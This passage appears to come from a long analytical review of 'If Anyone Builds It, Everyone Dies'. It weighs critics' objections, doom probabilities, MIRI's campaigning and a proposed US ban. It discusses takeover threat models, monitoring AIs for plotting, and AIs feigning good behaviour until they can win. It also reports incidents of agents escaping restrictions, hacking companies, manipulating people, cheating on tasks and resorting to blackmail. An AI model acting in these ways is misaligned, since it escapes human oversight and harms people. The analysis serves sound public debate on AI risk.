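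Developers would have to prevent all this on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin*. The book compares the task to three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for a single weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that aligning a superintelligence is far beyond humanity's current knowledge and skill.

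They therefore want a treaty that halts all research that could lead to superintelligence. It would place anyone who owned more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 under international monitoring. For readers who are not fully convinced, they recommend at least something like MIRI's off-switch. MIRI has published a sample treaty to show that a halt is possible. It has also compared several ways of governing AI and found that only a halt avoids an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That finding depends heavily on the premises above, because someone who thought alignment was merely difficult would probably find other options acceptable too.

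### How the title states the case

The book's central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The title leaves out both conditions, on techniques and on understanding. It also gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares are 90% sure or 99.9% sure. MIRI is a little more careful in *The Problem*, which says a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue goals and "very likely" to pursue the wrong ones. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome", so it allows that humanity might survive.

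Yudkowsky and Soares qualify their case elsewhere, but mostly on points that don't change their conditional estimate. They present Sable's story as one of many ways the future could go. In the supplement, they call it a hard question whether one AI would dominate or several would reach similar ability, and they grant that some historical comparisons make alignment look easier. When Soares has said in interviews that disaster isn't inevitable, he has meant that people could decide not to build superintelligence. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast interview with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, the host called the book "unequivocal", which is a fair description of its main claim.

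The limit to present understanding has a larger effect. If researchers came to understand AI far better before anyone built a superintelligence, the book's sentence would no longer apply, even if chips and training methods had barely changed. A reader could therefore accept the sentence as nearly certain and still think doom fairly unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect understanding to improve nearly enough in time, so a good part of their confidence depends on a forecast about research.

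### Whether an AI would want humanity gone

A critic in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. If that is right, it undermines the case for the risk itself and not just their confidence, because an AI that wanted nothing would have no reason to remove anyone. When the review reappeared in 2026, however, the critic added a note about a recent Anthropic experiment. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would lead to the punishment.

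The models seem to have acted to spare someone harm, which is a kind aim but was not the task they had been given. The experiment is better evidence that AIs develop aims of their own than that those aims are alien to human ones, and the book's argument depends on both claims.

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier thought the way AIs are made might count against the claim that their motives would be alien. The most capable AIs learn from human writing, which is full of human values and habits of thought. Where they have gone wrong, their motives have been easy enough to understand. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because flattery keeps people using them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage at a journalist. Collier replied that jealousy is hardly alien and that developers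 had since made such outbursts very rare.

This was part of Collier's broader complaint that the book is less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. In 2006 he expected programmers to write AIs by hand, but he had already concluded that their values would turn out alien, because those values would change drastically as an AI improved itself. Collier argued that if this is still the real reason, it hardly matters that today's AIs are grown, and the chapter about growing them adds little to the argument. She recommended the old posts to anyone who wanted the actual argument. She disagrees with that argument too, but thinks it makes sense on its own terms. Her charge of incoherence is therefore mainly a reason to be less sure of what the book says, and doesn't particularly suggest that AI is safe.

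Rob Bensinger of MIRI has given a version of the premise that depends less on how AIs are built. He argued that training a mind to succeed tends to fill it with many partly conflicting drives, which happen to balance out into good behaviour under training conditions. Developers who see misbehaviour patch it without finding the cause, and the patch can fail when a user switches to Portuguese, for example. This argument doesn't need the comparison with evolution, so it avoids Kraus's objection that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. People can also check Bensinger's argument against present AIs, but they can observe only that the drives are messy. It takes a further argument to show that the drives would leave no room for people.

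The reviewer for Transformer objected to that further argument on the grounds that humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better, and found no compelling explanation of this in the book. A possible reply, from The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that people already have to work quite hard to avoid wiping out other species by accident. Even if the monkey comparison holds, people who survived as monkeys do now, on land that AI had no use for, would have permanently lost control of their future. A doom estimate that covers permanent catastrophes as well as extinction would therefore hardly change.

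The Argument's reviewer was more interested in the premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no other long-term goals. Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this premise. The reviewer thought most people imagine a much better ChatGPT, not an independent agent. Companies are trying to build agents anyway, because an AI employee that can plan and act is worth more than one that only answers questions. The reviewer guessed that current projects will produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but well short of it in general. That guess doesn't contradict the book's conditional claim, but it lowers the overall estimate of doom.

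### Whether it would win

Sable overcomes every obstacle, but Kraus read this part of the book as a list of ways people could stop a real Sable. AI companies could guard their models better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could continuously read an AI's memory and messages for signs of plotting. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other capable AIs that could oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that humanity wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on its side, and that they might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus thought imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent such cooperation.

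The Argument's reviewer considered this the book's strongest premise and drew on experience as a parent to defend it. A five-year-old can't trick an adult for long, because the child doesn't know which clues will reveal the trick. Human plans to contain a superintelligence reminded the reviewer of kindergartners planning a cookie raid. People might also fail to carry out a good plan if they had one, since the United States can't reliably keep its best AI chips from being sold to China.

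The comparison with a parent fits an AI whose advantage over people is enormous. Kraus's defences make most sense against an AI only somewhat better than the best humans, and he doubted that such an AI could quickly invent something like the microscopic self-replicating factories in the Sable story. The comparison and Kraus's argument could both be right about different AIs. How much the defences would help then depends on whether somewhat-superhuman AIs come first, and for how long. Kraus did not think this made the danger small. He wrote that it was far too early for sceptics to declare victory, so his doubts about who would win count only against near-certainty.

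### One try, and the years before it

Collier thought the whole argument rested on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go quickly and sharply from less capable than people to far more capable, probably by improving itself. She found two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. Without fast takeoff, she argued, developers would get more than one try, because they could learn from AIs nearly as capable as the dangerous one. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

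Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after humanity has lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument works without a fast takeoff. Harms seems to be right about what happens in the story. He also thought Collier had misread Yudkowsky and Soares as calling present research irrelevant, when they consider it insufficient. If astronomers spotted an asteroid late, engineers would get only one chance to deflect it, however much they knew about spacecraft. Harms agreed that studying weaker AIs can teach people a lot, but said it gives nobody experience with an AI that could take over.

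This answers the charge that "one try" requires a sudden jump, but it does less to show that the try will probably fail. Harms granted that a long, slow period with AIs that aren't yet very dangerous would help, and an engineer who has practised for years on similar problems can sometimes get a new one right the first time. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier alignment methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after tests done only on Earth. Kraus responded with a similar objection, saying he could not see why they expected such a sharp divide between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that can kill everyone.

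Commenters on LessWrong raised a related objection to MIRI's essay *The Problem*. The version posted there said that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon far outstrips any human. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, among other things. A MIRI employee agreed that the passage was hyperbolic and thought it needed rewriting. MIRI's site makes the milder claim that computers have "generally" ended up far better and faster at tasks people have automated.

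Shlegeris cared about the exaggeration because it left out the possibility that AIs about as good as people at programming and research will exist for several years before superintelligence. In that case, the world that faces superintelligence would be very different from today's. Those AIs could do much of the work on alignment, and everyone would have seen what AI can do. He thought a three-year window of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, which would lower an estimate of 90% to 30%. The same employee asked whether such a window would really change what people should do. Shlegeris answered that an argument shouldn't skip those years even if its conclusion would still hold, since many of its most thoughtful readers disagree about that part.

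Another staff member argued that the people counting on the window, not MIRI, were overconfident, because they were too sure they knew what it would look like. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs could do the alignment work. They argue that an AI clever enough to find a solution independently would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus found it hard to rule out an AI that was useful enough to help and still aligned enough not to murder anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule it out almost completely to be nearly certain of doom, so they bear the heavier burden of proof.

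Yudkowsky joined the discussion and denied that gradual progress removes the problem. If a city raises a dragon, what people learned while it was small must still be true on the day it can burn the city, however slowly it grew. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. Careful observers might have seen early signs of twelve and imagined another six in advance, but the remaining six would surprise them.

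Shlegeris accepted that the two situations differ, but he thought Yudkowsky had to say which differences would break the safety methods, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He worried most that an AI might deliberately behave well until it could win, which would make passing earlier tests weak evidence of safety. But he saw no particular reason why methods that prevent such scheming would fail just when an AI becomes able to take over. His objections challenge the claim that nearly every path leads to disaster, but they don't rule disaster out.

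Forecasts of the window have since become shorter. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development, and expected AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. That forecast leaves society little time with near-human AIs, which weakens the hope Shlegeris attached to a three-year window. Jurkovic concluded that in many cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require pausing or greatly slowing development within six to twelve months.

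Yudkowsky and Soares are also pessimistic because of how they have seen companies behave. Bensinger recalled that after years of debate over whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, companies hurried to connect their best AIs to the internet. Kraus thought the book took this pessimism too far. In its scenario, the AI Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem when the book came out, yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. If people respond even moderately better than that, some of the book's disasters don't happen. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, a claim about politics that Kraus thought would need a book of its own.

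### How much risk a halt needs

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X and was disappointed because he had hoped for the strongest version of the authors' arguments. He called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", but thought the proposed halt was very unlikely to happen and might do harm, for example if it stopped the leading developers while others caught up. He also thought proposing it distracted from more concrete measures.

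In a long reply, Bensinger read MacAskill as asking governments to stand aside and let companies race, in the hope that progress would be gradual and that AIs would help align their successors. He wrote that this staked all of humanity on a single plan. He argued that it was hard to be more than 90% confident that everything MacAskill relied on would hold, which left at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin, and that nobody would put their family on a plane with that chance of crashing.

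MacAskill replied that he believed almost none of this. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down once it starts to accelerate its own development. He described the risk of takeover as high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%, and had given his own estimate as 1–10% on a podcast. He thought it was the book that relied on a single measure, since it treats a global halt as the only thing that makes a real difference. He also pointed out that Bensinger's one-in-ten chance of ruin was not what Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for. If they thought present research was insufficient, he asked, how could they be so confident that all of it combined, with help from AIs and extra time, would still be insufficient?

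Bensinger didn't answer that directly in the exchange, but he apologised for any misreading and linked to MacAskill's reply at the top of his post. His plane example makes a different point, that a person can want to stop even when the risk is 10%. The Argument's reviewer used a similar example, a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing, which any sensible person would ground before inspecting. But grounding a plane has few drawbacks, and at a 10% risk people would have to weigh those of a worldwide halt.

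They also disagree about the drawbacks. Collier reported that more mainstream safety organisations thought the chip rules impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Harms answered that eight such chips cost over $200,000, that few people keep them at home, and that everyone could keep using existing AIs. He accepted that the world would miss out on any growth new AIs might bring. His answer works quite well for the first years of a halt, but a halt lasting decades would mean losing far more growth.

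Shlegeris told Bensinger that much weaker claims than near-certainty would support most of the policies they both cared about. Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise the stronger claim anyway, and Shlegeris thought the book failed to justify it. But Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes him as putting "maybe 20%" on misaligned AI ending normal life for his readers within a year, whether through death, enslavement, war or released bioweapons. MacAskill is more optimistic. Both men regard the risk as serious but dispute the near-certainty and the single remedy.

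### Multiplying the premises

Doubts that are modest one at a time can take a lot off the total. Suppose doom follows from building superintelligence only if four things are true:

1. Training leaves the AI with aims that have no place for people.
2. Nothing that researchers learn from weaker AIs lets them correct this in time.
3. The AI tries to take control.
4. It succeeds, and humanity never recovers.

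The chance that all four steps are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The table uses invented figures to show the result for someone who is equally sure of each step.

| Confidence in each step | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |

Most people would consider 90% confidence high, but 90% on each step gives a total of only about two in three. Reaching 95% overall would require an average of almost 99% on each step. The same arithmetic applies to the wording of *The Problem*. If "very likely" means 90%, then an AI that very likely has goals, and very likely has the wrong ones, is 81% likely to have wrong goals, before accounting for whether it would win.

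Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to assign any stage a probability of 99%. They also tend to judge each stage on its own, even though the early stages, if true, would be strong evidence for the later ones.

Another invented example shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is extremely hard, which would make each of the four steps 99% likely, and a 20% chance that it is fairly easy, which would make each 50% likely. Averaged over both cases, each step is about 89% likely, and multiplying four of those gives 63%. The correct answer is 78%, because the likelihood of all four steps depends on how hard alignment is.

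Yudkowsky's dragon example adds a reason for a higher estimate, because it describes many separate ways to fail, any one of which is enough. If each of his six unforeseen changes had an independent 20% chance of breaking the safety methods, there would be a 74% chance that at least one did.

Careless multiplication can make doom look too unlikely, but correcting the mistake doesn't by itself produce near-certainty. The 78% in the example is high mainly because it starts from 80% confidence that alignment is extremely hard, and someone who wants to reach 99% has to start from something close to 99%. Bensinger used the same reasoning against MacAskill when he doubted that a set of hopeful premises could be more than 90% likely to all be true, though Bensinger denied that he was committing the fallacy. He only needed to show that some danger remained, which is much easier than showing that there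 is almost no hope.

### The authors' review after a year

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), published on 16 September 2026, a year after the book, considers how the book has aged. It begins with what had happened since the book came out. In 2025 AI agents became able to do software tasks that take people hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack at the level of a national government, and in April the company announced a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

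In May, agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and got onto the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people instead. OpenAI didn't disclose its incident until the end of July, and in August it emerged that the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Yudkowsky and colleagues described swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on their tasks, acquire resources and get internet access.

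Some of this is uncomfortably close to the Sable story, in which an AI gets past its safeguards and runs where its makers can't watch it. The year's events support the premises that training produces unintended aims and that companies are slow to notice or admit trouble. They are weaker evidence that extinction is nearly certain, because people who expect gradual progress had predicted smaller failures like these, which people would survive and could study.

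In a comment on *The Problem*, Yudkowsky had asked Shlegeris how many new failures he would need to see before he expected another. Shlegeris said his optimism depended on developers finding methods that worked well against cheating, then seeing those methods keep working as AIs slowly improved. The agents were still cheating in the summer of 2026.

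## How the message reached the public and politicians

Far more people have probably heard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than have read it. They know it from an interview, a short clip or a headline, each of which leaves out most of the argument. By 2026 several other groups were also warning the public about superintelligence, so a politician who wants to ban it may not have gotten the idea from MIRI.

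### The book and the interviews

About a week after publication, the book ranked seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic nonfiction, and eighth among hardcovers. These ranks come from MIRI's own social media posts, reproduced by lightnews.app (2025). A rank only compares a book's sales with those of other books that week, so it is hard to infer how many copies people bought. MIRI disclosed that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. By mid-2026 there were editions in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. The Mandarin edition may matter more than its sales would suggest, because a worldwide halt would need China's agreement.

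Reviewers were divided, but the book drew endorsements from an unusually wide range of people, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and former Trump White House adviser Steve Bannon. Few of them could check how training shapes an AI's aims, but their praise could still lead people who trust them to buy the book, and perhaps to believe it.

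Within days of the book's publication, Yudkowsky and Soares appeared live on CNN, ABC News Live and Bannon's show *War Room*, where Bannon called the book "a must read for every person in this nation". They then gave longer interviews to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the YouTube educator Hank Green. MIRI estimates that all these appearances drew millions of views, a total that counts people more than once if they watched several interviews.

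Green gave the argument a serious hearing. He interviewed one of the authors on his personal channel, and another safety group paid for an episode on his science channel. Afterwards he told a reporter that he took all the views he had heard seriously but leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Since Green came away unconvinced, many of his viewers probably did too.

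Soares continued to make public appearances in 2026. A clip from a talk he gave at Harvard went viral on TikTok, and MIRI has cited a survey of that audience as a sign of its effect. He was also one of six panellists in a debate on AI hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed the event by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Tyson may already have held that view, and with six panellists it is hard to know how much Soares influenced him.

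A headline could make Soares sound less worried than he was. In October 2026, he told the head of *The Atlantic* that he saw a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have a decade left. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) then carried a headline saying he believed AI "could" wipe out humanity within a decade, wording that would also fit a 5% chance.

### The AI Doc, online creators and AI StopWatch

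For 2026, MIRI planned to make less new material and give more help to people who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. The most prominent of their projects was the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which MIRI had no part in making. In it, the director Daniel Roher investigates the risks of AI while he prepares for the birth of a child. He interviewed two MIRI staff members, including Yudkowsky.

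The film opened on 26 March 2026 and sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Its makers told MIRI that this was more than the average documentary sells in its whole run. Some of the tickets went to people who already agreed with MIRI, since it had asked its newsletter readers to buy seats for the opening weekend and bring friends and family, according to a summary on 4o4-ai. MIRI thought the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass" and hoped that streaming would help.

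By April the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, more than seventy for every ticket the film sold in those ten days. It prominently featured Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, so viewers who found it frightening may have been responding to someone outside MIRI.

The same is true of much of the online video about AI risk. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, has funded 30 media projects. Many of these videos leave out the most dire forecasts, and a video's success can have little to do with its argument. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment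 in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. When the video failed, he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views.

In mid-2026, MIRI announced its own experiment in this area, a news outlet called AI StopWatch. MIRI's writers post news and commentary every day, with a daily digest and a podcast version. MIRI had put off this kind of quick, reactive content in 2024 while it worked on the book and website. StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", or low-quality AI-generated material. MIRI hopes that readers who aren't worried about extinction will come for these subjects and then be more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger.

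This approach is gentler than the one MIRI set out in 2024, when it wanted to shatter the Overton window. MIRI has not softened its claim about extinction, but some readers will now encounter that claim only after months of reading about other things. By then they may trust the writers, which is a fair reason to hear them out, but being right about privacy or job losses is weak evidence of being right about superintelligence. MIRI gave no readership figures when it announced the outlet.

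### Sherman, and MIRI's own draft agreement

The easiest link to document between the book and Congress is that Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, held up a copy there in January 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recalled this proudly in their anniversary post. The gesture shows that Sherman knew of the book and wanted others to notice it, but he may have been worried about AI before he came across it.

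Sherman's worry also differs somewhat from the book's. His office describes his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, as a response to the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, and complains that almost nobody is researching how to keep AI from becoming self-aware. Yudkowsky and Soares also fear such an AI, but their argument doesn't require it to be aware of anything. Judging by its name, Sherman's bill is meant to produce research and threat assessments, which is much less than a halt to AI development.

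MIRI has also approached governments directly. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and Aaron Scher of the technical governance team was invited to brief the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers on how to verify limits on AI. MIRI's influence on Congress is less well documented. The main evidence is MIRI's report that unnamed members said the book had affected their thinking.

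MIRI developed the proposal it brings to such meetings over the course of 2025. In May its governance researchers published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four futures. In one, governments regulate AI as lightly as they do now, and in another, countries slow each other's projects through sabotage and threats. The paper favours the future in which governments set up MIRI's off-switch and then use it. It describes the current course as having an "unacceptably high likelihood" of ending in extinction but gives no number.

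In September MIRI put an annotated draft treaty on the book's website. Its governance team had written the treaty with Yudkowsky, Soares and others, and then developed it into a draft international agreement, with supporting articles on particular points. Bourgon has discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking what such an agreement would need, including chip tracking, inspections and limits on training.

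MIRI said in December 2025 that it was only beginning to turn this work into steps a legislator could take immediately, such as a law requiring tamper-proof checks on how chips are used. It reported that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers insightful, but it did not name a government that had taken up the draft.

### Sanders and the bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has come closer to MIRI's position than almost any other well-known American politician. He was worried before the book came out, saying in a mid-2025 interview that very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI, and that this was not science fiction. In early 2026 he travelled to California to meet industry leaders. *‘Slow this thing down’*, from Sanders's office, reports that he and Representative Ro Khanna declined to say which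 technology executives they had met. Sanders also made a popular video with Ladish about superhuman AI.

Sanders held a forum on the existential threat from AI at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. The speakers were Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese specialists in AI governance, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined from China. None of the four works at MIRI, but it publicised the forum in its newsletter. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who host a podcast critical of claims about AI, associated the event with Tegmark's institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they treated it as a stage in the senator's "descent into doomerism".

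Responsible Statecraft reported that the people in the room were mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for letting foreigners tell the United States how to regulate AI. Sanders later asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, and compared the task to the nuclear arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. MIRI wants much the same from the two governments, but so do Tegmark and others.

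On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. There was a bill in Britain too, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported the following week. Sanders and Casar published the details of theirs on 23 September:

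- Nobody could ever develop or deploy superintelligence, and an individual who tried could spend up to 20 years in prison.
- Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and get approval before release.
- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

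The pause is weaker than MIRI's halt because it ends once the rules exist, while MIRI has spoken of a halt lasting decades. The permanent ban may be stricter than it looks. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for something far more capable. Read literally, the bill could ban an AI about as good as a competent professional at most office work.

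The bill's timing fits MIRI's campaign, and its international provisions resemble what MIRI had been proposing. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, doesn't mention MIRI or the book. In it, the two politicians support their case by citing that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked other companies, and promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop if their systems became unsafe. Those events could explain a bill in September even if MIRI had never changed its strategy. MIRI may have made legislators quicker to see the incidents as signs of something worse, but establishing that would require testimony from Sanders, Casar or their staff.

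The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the danger, preferred "a more measured approach" while praising the sponsors, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

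### Which estimates the politicians repeat

Sanders and Casar have taken up something close to MIRI's remedy without its near-certainty of doom. The main estimate at the April forum was Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. All four panellists agreed that warnings like his were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at "a lot higher than 20%", which could mean 40% or 95%.

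At the unveiling of the bill, Sanders spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. Humanity has survived both kinds of disaster, so these comparisons suggest something much smaller than extinction. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quoted a warning in its headline that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", which gives no probability.

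Campaigners for the bill have preferred a modest estimate. In *Congress*, a petition asking members of Congress to pass the bill, the environmental group Food & Water Watch says top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In September, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* had reported a similar figure as one Anthropic researcher's estimate for the next ten years. If that was the source, the petition attributed one researcher's estimate to several scientists and left out the ten-year limit.

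Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, came closest to MIRI's wording when he endorsed the bill. He said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". MIRI has used almost the same phrase, though Scholz could easily have reached it independently.

It makes sense that politicians don't quote Yudkowsky. For many voters, a 10% chance that everyone dies is frightening enough to justify drastic action, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, is an easier authority to cite. A senator who claimed near-certainty would have to defend every step of the book's argument. MIRI can therefore gain allies for a ban on superintelligence without persuading them of its estimate, so the growth of that alliance is poor evidence that the estimate has spread.

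### Who paid for the campaign

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019, also tested whether donors would pay for advocacy. It raised about $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI wanted, including a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Apart from the grant, the money came from about 350 people, who gave nearly a third of it on 31 December, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

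Of these donors, 195 were new to MIRI and 155 were returning. The new donors gave 38% of the money, an average of about $3,500 each, and the returning donors gave 62%, about $7,200 each. Some of the new donors may have found MIRI through the book, while others may have followed it for years, since it hadn't asked for money in six years. Either way, only a few hundred people donated, compared with millions of views.

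Two gifts in early 2026 then brought in far more than the fundraiser had. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which took MIRI past its original target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift made up about 60% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in these months and exceeds MIRI's projected spending for all of 2026. As a result, MIRI has roughly tripled its reserves.

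Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Political groups funded by the AI industry accuse safety campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic over its rivals. The accusation doesn't fit MIRI well, because the halt MIRI wants would stop everyone's frontier work, including Anthropic's.

### What MIRI is doing with the attention

In autumn 2026 MIRI announced in the post "Meeting the moment" that the global conversation on AI had begun. It gave the immediate causes as the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AIs. All of these originated inside the AI companies. Scher wrote in a separate statement that the danger had only recently become known in the policy world after more than two decades of warnings. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky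 endorsed the statement for MIRI.

MIRI has used the opening partly to answer objections that officials are likely to raise. One memo disputes the idea that a government could simply shut down a rogue AI, arguing that AI agents will soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. Another, which MIRI updated in October, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures to show that China is willing to discuss global rules.

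In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign for the general public with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that companies have accepted on everyone's behalf. The first is that AIs are already escaping control, and the site gives the example of an OpenAI test in which around 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The next two are that nobody understands how AIs work and that companies keep breaking their safety commitments. Visitors can check the incidents and broken commitments against the news reports and company documents the site cites, which is harder to do with a probability of extinction.

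MIRI also planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc wrote that the film gave no reason for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything people love, and that viewers might confuse "superintelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. Another user replied that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments, and that films like *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar. rcc agreed about the emotional appeal but argued that most people's picture of AI comes from bad help-desk chatbots rather than *The Terminator*.

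## What surveys show about hearers' estimates

The most direct measurement of how MIRI's message affects hearers comes from a book talk that Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares and the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, asked the audience the same questions before and after the talk (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes a permanent catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. But most people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by only about 6 points, so the change in the median overstates how persuasive the talk was.

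### The Harvard talk

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One objection was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience probably heard more opposing arguments than most people who see Soares in a short clip.

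For the main question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were told to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they picked one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the medians of 50% and 70% stand for the ranges 40–60% and 60–80%.

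The assumption about companies rules out a halt, so this is close to an estimate of the risk if superintelligence is built, though the companies could still fail to build it. A listener who expected governments to step in could have a far lower overall estimate. It would therefore be wrong to say that the typical listener left thinking doom was 70% likely.

The organisers publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match answers to both surveys for 89 people. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the risk or knew the subject at expert level.

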